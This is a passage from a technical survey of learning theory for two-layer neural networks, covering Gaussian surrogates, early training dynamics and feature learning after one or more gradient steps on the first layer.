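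Wen and colleagues proved that the training errors of the network and the conditional surrogate agree in the limit when n and p are of order d². The difference shrinks at least as fast as an unspecified power of 1/d. Like Hu and Lu's proof, theirs replaces examples one at a time, but it does so in two rounds. The first round makes the terms above degree two Gaussian, and the second makes the quadratic terms Gaussian. Under further conditions, the test errors agree too.

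The proof's assumptions do not cover all the experiments. The activation must be a polynomial, and the loss must be convex with bounded first three derivatives, although according to the paper the squared loss needs only minor changes to the proof. The linear coefficient μ1 must also shrink like a small power of 1/d. This last condition is technical. Without it, the linear part of the features has d eigenvalues that grow like d, and the second round of replacements cannot control them. The ReLU experiment with hinge loss violates all three conditions, so only simulation supports the conditional surrogate in that case.

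Once the values of t are fixed, the rest of the surrogate is Gaussian, and the convex Gaussian min-max theorem reduces training to a few scalar unknowns. Wen and colleagues used this to predict when a classifier with random features can fit every training label. In simulations with d = 50 and n = 0.45d², labels followed a logistic model with a single-index signal of adjustable strength. For random labels, the threshold is at p = n/2, as in Cover's result. With a signal, the conditional surrogate predicted the simulated threshold closely, whereas the Gaussian model predicted it incorrectly. In another simulation, with d = 30 and n = 2.5d², the true classes met at two parallel hyperplanes, a boundary that no linear classifier can reproduce. The conditional surrogate correctly predicted how often the network chose each class along a line crossing both hyperplanes.

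Wen and colleagues defer the full error formulas to one companion paper and sample sizes that grow as higher powers of d to another. For n of order d³, the surrogate would also have to keep cubic terms along the important directions. Yaakoubi and colleagues (2026) start from the learner instead of the target. In their projection-plus-noise formula, the average trained weights pick out the non-Gaussian part of the score, which is the chi-squared term in the quadratic example. Their theory covers sample sizes proportional to the number of features but does not derive the features from a network. The conditional surrogate does derive them from a network, but using it requires knowing which directions the label depends on, and these are usually unknown for real data.

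## When the first layer has been trained

Training changes the first layer of most networks too, and a surrogate built from the initial weights then stops matching the network. How soon this happens depends on the number and size of the gradient steps.

### How long a linear model tracks the network

Early in training, a network can be so close to a linear model that the two make nearly the same predictions. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, trained both by gradient descent on the same data, with the same learning rate η. Their network is

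f(x) = (1/√p) Σⱼ aⱼσ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩/√d)

The starting weights wⱼ are standard Gaussian vectors, and the output weights aⱼ are ±1. The neurons come in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero. When only the first layer trains, the outputs of the two models nearly agree, on average over the inputs, at every step up to

T = C·(d log d)/η

where C is a constant. On well-conditioned data, this is long enough for the linear model to reach its optimum. The theorem covers the common activations and any bounded labels. It requires n and p to grow at least like d^(1+α) for some α between 0 and 1/4, so both must be somewhat larger than in the proportional regime.

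This is a stronger kind of agreement than that of the surrogates in earlier sections, which match errors but not individual predictions.

The proof compares kernels. With squared loss, a small gradient step changes the network's outputs f on the training inputs by about (η/n)K(y − f), where K is the tangent kernel matrix. At the start, K is close to (μ1²XXᵀ + constant·11ᵀ)/d, the kernel matrix of a linear model. The linear kernel has an operator norm of order n/d, and its distance from K is at most of order n/d^(1+α). Over T steps, this distance can change the outputs by a relative amount of about

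(ηT/n)·n/d^(1+α) = C·(log d)/d^α

which vanishes as d grows. The full proof also has to bound how far K moves during training.

The sample size n may be any power of d, including sizes at which a random-feature model trained to the end would learn quadratic terms. This is possible because gradient descent fits the quadratic part of the kernel later than the linear part, since the quadratic part has eigenvalues of order at most n/d², compared with n/d for the linear part.

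If the second layer also trains, the linear model needs one more feature that depends on ‖x‖, the length of x. This feature vanishes for odd activations but can matter for the ReLU. Hu and colleagues showed that a plain linear model tracked a ReLU network badly when the target contained ‖x‖.

In their main simulation, an erf network with 256 neurons was trained on 20,000 Gaussian inputs with d = 50. Its training and test losses were indistinguishable from the linear model's for about 1,000 steps, after which the linear model stopped improving and the network continued. On CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and horses, reduced to 192 input dimensions, the test losses of two networks with four hidden layers, one fully connected and one convolutional, also followed the linear model's for about 1,000 steps. The CIFAR-10 results support the theory beyond two layers and Gaussian inputs. In *SGD on Neural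 Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues had already observed that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier, but they left the reason open.

### Means and covariances first

Researchers have also studied which properties of the data a network uses at each stage of training. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt trained separate ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on each of three imitations of it. In the simplest imitation, each class was a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the real images in that class. The other two came from generative image models and were more realistic. All the networks started from the same weights and were tested on real images.

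| Training data | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | About 50 |
| Images from generative adversarial networks | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | About 2,000 |

Refinetti and colleagues explain the order with a single neuron. Its weights first point along the difference between the two class means, then turn toward Fisher's linear discriminant, which also accounts for the covariance within each class. Fourth-order statistics affect the weights only after that.

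In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. Early in training, the networks classified artificial images well if the images had the right class means and covariances, but they later lost this ability. The networks also assigned real images to the wrong class when the images' pixel statistics had been edited to match that class. This happened between roughly steps 16 and 4,096, most often around step 512. The Pythia language models showed a similar early pattern on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, but later they used the context to improve again.

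These results support describing the data early in training as one Gaussian per class. They are weaker evidence for a linear network, because a classifier that uses a different covariance for each class can be quadratic in x.

### Why the first gradient step is nearly rank one

The effect of a single gradient step on the first layer can be calculated in detail. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyzed this step in the proportional regime with isotropic Gaussian inputs. They scaled the network as

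f(x) = (1/√p) Σⱼ aⱼσ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)

where each wⱼ has length close to one and each aⱼ is random with variance 1/p. The extra factor 1/√p makes the initial output tiny, which forces the weights to move far if the network is to fit the labels. A step of size η on the squared loss gives

wⱼ → wⱼ + ηaⱼ·(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))·σ′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩)·xᵢ

Two approximations simplify this update. The initial output f(xᵢ) is of order 1/√p, so it can be dropped. The slope σ′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩) can be split into its average, which is μ1, and a fluctuation. Keeping only the average gives

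W → W + ημ1·abᵀ, where b = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

All neurons thus move along the same direction b, by amounts proportional to their output weights, and the change in W has rank one. The fluctuations mostly cancel. Ba and colleagues proved that the operator norm of the fluctuations is smaller than that of the rank-one part by a factor of about √n, up to logarithms.

For a single-index target with direction β and linear Hermite coefficient c₁, the average of yx is c₁β. The sampling error of b has a squared length of about E[y²]·d/n, so the squared cosine between b and β tends to

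c₁² / (c₁² + E[y²]·d/n)

For a noiseless tanh target, this is 0.65 with two samples per dimension and 0.79 with four. The nonlinear part of the target affects it only through E[y²], where it acts as noise. If c₁ = 0, as for y = ⟨β, x⟩² − 1, b is unrelated to β and the step does not recover β.

### Small steps leave the network linear

Suppose that η stays fixed as the dimensions grow. The rank-one change then has about the same operator norm as W itself. It produces a spike among the singular values of W if

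ημ1·√(c₁² + E[y²]·d/n) > (p/d)^(1/4)

For a tanh network and a noiseless tanh target, with n = 4d and p = 2d, this requires η > 2.9. At η = 5, the squared cosine between the spike's singular vector and β is 0.57. Below the threshold, the singular vector carries no information about β.

Although the spike is visible in the spectrum, each weight vector moves by only about 1/√p. The rows of W remain nearly perpendicular and of nearly unit length, so the activation's constants stay the same. The surrogate needs only the updated weights:

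σ(W₁x) → μ1W₁x + μ⋆z

Ba and colleagues proved that this surrogate gives the correct limiting test error for ridge regression on the new features after any fixed number of steps with fixed η. The proof requires an odd activation and a fresh sample for training the output weights.

As with untrained random features, the test error therefore cannot fall below the variance of the target's nonlinear part. Within this limit, one small step always lowers the error if c₁ and μ₁ are nonzero. The gain disappears as p/d grows, because a very wide random-feature model already has a lower error before the step.

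In simulations with d = 512, averaged over 50 runs, the predicted errors matched those of tanh networks learning softplus and ReLU targets. They also matched those of a ReLU network learning a tanh target early in a 50-step run at η = 0.2.

The surrogate failed when training lasted longer. With ReLU features, a ReLU target, p = 2d and η = 0.1, it began to overestimate the test error at around 30 steps, about when the network's output began to correlate with the nonlinear part of the target. The theorem allows any fixed number of steps as d tends to infinity, but it does not give the number of steps for which the surrogate stays accurate at a particular d.

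### A step that grows like the square root of the width

With η of order √p, the change to each weight vector is as large as the vector itself. Neuron j then receives roughly

⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + kⱼ⟨β, x⟩, where kⱼ = ημ1c₁aⱼ

if b points along β. Averaging over neurons with similar values of kⱼ = k gives the function E[σ(kt + G)] of t = ⟨β, x⟩, which is a smoothed copy of the activation. Ba and colleagues define τ as the smallest expected squared distance between such a function and the target, over all k. For bounded activations and a suitable penalty, they proved that the test error is at most

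10τ + C(√(τd/n) + d/n)

once n/d is large enough. If both the activation and the target are the error function erf, then τ = 0, with the minimum at k = √3. Without a first-layer step, the error of this network cannot fall below 0.040, the variance of erf's nonlinear part. After one large step, it tends to zero as n/d grows. The theorem also implies that a tanh network can beat the best linear model on a tanh target.

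The result depends on the combination of activation and target. For a softplus network with a softplus target, τ is about 0.03. In simulations at d = 1,024, the network's test error stayed above zero even with the largest steps. Ba and colleagues expect most targets to need more than one step.

### Thresholds between small and large steps

Between these extremes, the network gains polynomial degrees one at a time. The counting argument from the section on dominant directions shows where. After the step, a typical neuron's correlation with b is of order η/√p. The terms of degree k in all the features then have a combined length of order

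√p·(η/√p)ᵏ

which reaches order one when η = p^((k−1)/(2k)). This gives p^(1/4) for quadratic terms and p^(1/3) for cubic ones.

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, proved that these are the right thresholds for isotropic Gaussian inputs. If η lies between n^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ)) and n^(ℓ/(2ℓ+2)), feature j at a new input x is its initial value plus

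Σₖ (μₖ/√k!)·(ημ1aⱼ⟨b, x⟩)ᵏ for k = 1, …, ℓ

up to an error that is negligible in operator norm. Each nonzero term adds a spike to the singular values of the feature matrix. The corresponding left singular vectors span the same space as the powers of ⟨b, x⟩, evaluated at the training inputs. One can therefore keep the ordinary linear surrogate for the initial features and add these terms.

| Growth of η | Range at n = 1,000, ignoring constants | Highest degree of ⟨b, x⟩ |
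|---|---|---|
| Slower than n^(1/4) | Below 5.6 | 1 |
| Between n^(1/4) and n^(1/3) | 5.6 to 10 | 2 |
| Between n^(1/3) and n^(3/8) | 10 to 13 | 3 |
| Between n^(3/8) and n^(2/5) | 13 to 16 | 4 |

The ranges are so narrow at this size that the transitions are unlikely to be sharp. An activation can also skip a degree. The ReLU, for example, gains no cubic spike because its μ3 is 0.

Moniri and colleagues calculated the drop in test error for the first two ranges. In the first range, the drop depends on how strong the target's linear part is, and the network still learns nothing nonlinear. In the second, there is an additional drop proportional to c₁⁴c₂², where c₂ is the target's quadratic coefficient. The factor c₁⁴ appears because the network finds the direction through the target's linear part. For a purely quadratic target, the test error does not drop in the limit, however large μ2 is.

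They tested this with centred ReLU features, n = 1,000, p = 500 and d = 300. One target was linear with noise, and the other replaced the noise with a quadratic term of the same variance. The errors for the two targets coincided while η was below n^(1/4). Above this value, the network had a lower error on the quadratic target. They caution that convergence to the limit can be slow, and they leave open what happens exactly at the thresholds and at η of order √n, where the number of spikes diverges.

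### A surrogate with one learned direction

For gradient steps of order √p, no finite list of powers is enough. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) keeps the full nonlinearity along the learned direction and replaces the rest with a linear model plus noise. This surrogate resembles the conditional Gaussian one, but here the special direction comes from the gradient, so it can be calculated from the data.

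In their setting, the activation is odd and all output weights start equal. With n₀ examples for the first step and an effective step size s, the update is

wⱼ → wⱼ + s·(1/n₀) Σᵢ yᵢσ′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩)xᵢ

To build the surrogate, first calculate b from these examples and let u = b/‖b‖. For theoretical predictions without data, three numbers describe the updated weights:

- the strength of the spike, r = sμ1√(c₁² + E[y²]·d/n₀)
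- its cosine with the target direction, γ = c₁/√(c₁² + E[y²]·d/n₀)
- the squared length of the remaining part of each weight vector, v = 1 + s²·Var[σ′(G)]·E[y²]·d/n₀

The fluctuations of σ′ that were negligible in operator norm reappear in v, because they add to the length of every weight vector.

Next, write t = ⟨u, x⟩. Given t, a neuron's argument is Gaussian with mean rt and variance v. The usual recipe for the three constants then gives three functions of t:

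μ0(t) = E[σ(g + rt)]

μ1(t) = E[gσ(g + rt)]/v

μ⋆(t)² = E[σ(g + rt)²] − μ0(t)² − v·μ1(t)²

where g is Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. The surrogate is

σ(W₁x) → μ0(t)·1 + μ1(t)·W′x + μ⋆(t)·z

where the rows of W′ are random with length √v. Setting r = 0 and v = 1 recovers the original surrogate.

As an example, take an erf network, a noiseless erf target, n₀ = 4d and s = 2. The formulas give γ = 0.89, r = 0.96 and v = 1.07. The first two functions are

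μ0(t) = erf(0.54t) and μ1(t) = 0.64·exp(−0.29t²)

If the second layer has unlimited width and data, the surrogate's test error is about 0.01, compared with 0.040 for the best linear model. The curved function μ0(t) can't achieve this alone, because u is 28 degrees away from β and functions of t therefore leave an error of at least 0.11. The linear term μ1(t)·W′x makes up most of the difference by adding information from the other directions.

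With finite width and data, the error depends on a few scalar unknowns, as in the section on classification. Cui and colleagues derived equations for them with the replica method, which does not give a full proof. They also approximated the remaining part of the weights as unstructured. The predicted errors still agreed closely with simulations of the original network at d = 2,000, with tanh features and tanh or sine targets. For the sine target, the error of a random-feature network stayed well above that of the best linear model, while networks with a trained first layer could have a lower error than the linear model.

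Equal starting output weights limit what the network can represent. As a function of t, its output can only combine μ0(t) and t·μ1(t). More data or a different penalty cannot remove the resulting error. If the starting output weights take several values, each group of neurons sharing a value has its own spike strength and contributes its own two functions. With enough different values, the network can approximate a large class of functions of t.

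A second limitation is that, when the target depends on several directions, one large step with a sample size proportional to d can learn a nonlinear function of only one direction. Cui and colleagues attribute this result to Dandi and co-authors (2023).

### Data with clusters and strong directions

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step*, extended the one-step theory to mixtures of Gaussians. Each component has mean zero and a covariance equal to the identity plus a few strong directions. In their first surrogate, the features are Gaussian given the input's mixture component, its projection on the gradient direction and its projections on the strong directions.

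A second, simpler surrogate replaces the activation with a polynomial and noise. The required degree depends on the product of the step size and the largest eigenvalue of the input covariance. If this product grows like d^β, a polynomial of degree l − 1 is enough when

(l − 2)/(l − 1) < β < (l − 1)/l

The linear surrogate is thus accurate for β < 1/2, and a quadratic one for β < 2/3. Demir and Doğan leave a factor of √p out of their update, so β = 1 corresponds to the step of order √p discussed above. For isotropic data, the condition is stricter than necessary, because values of β from 1/2 to 3/4 correspond to the first range of Moniri and colleagues, where a linear model suffices.

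Strong directions and large steps can therefore substitute for each other in making the network nonlinear. But when Demir and Doğan varied the two factors while keeping their product fixed, in simulations with 1,000 input dimensions and 1,000 samples, the test error was lower with stronger directions and smaller steps.

They also classified artificial clothing images from a generative network trained on Fashion-MNIST. A polynomial of degree at most five had nearly the same test error as the neural network. They had first centred the images of each class, rescaled them and added noise to make the data satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the experiment did not test whether the match would hold on unprocessed photographs.

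### Networks trained to convergence

Longer training changes the weights in ways that a single step does not. Ba and colleagues trained the first layer of a ReLU network to fit a sum of two ReLU neurons, with d = 512 and n = p = 10d, until the loss was below 0.001. The network's weight vectors moved far from their initial values and aligned with the two target directions. Without the extra factor 1/√p in the output, the weights stayed close to their initial values and the network learned no useful features.

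In a second experiment, they compared the kernel matrix of the hidden features with the labels during training. The two became aligned on both training and test data, but again only with the extra factor. A surrogate for such a network would need at least one special direction for each direction the network has learned.

The best evidence for Gaussian surrogates after long training comes from experiments that treat the trained features as given, such as the Fashion-MNIST test of Loureiro and colleagues described in the section on testing. In that test, the Gaussian model predicted the squared error but not the classification error. The method also requires training the network and measuring its features first, so it can predict what happens when the last layer is refitted, but not the result of training the whole network.

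The theorems on trained first layers stop much earlier in training. They apply to networks with one hidden layer and cover the early phase in which a linear model tracks the network, a fixed number of small steps, or a single large step. In 2024, Cui and colleagues named the analysis of several large steps, and ultimately of full training, as the next problems. A year later, Demir and Doğan relaxed the assumptions on the data but still analyzed only a single step.

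Another large gap between the theory and ordinary training is that the proofs use separate samples for the two layers. This suits transfer learning, where a pretrained first layer is applied to new data, but ordinary training uses the same examples for both layers. The first-layer weights then depend on every training input, so the features of a training example are distributed differently from those of a fresh one. The proofs do not carry over to this case because they assume that the output layer's training examples are independent of the first-layer weights.
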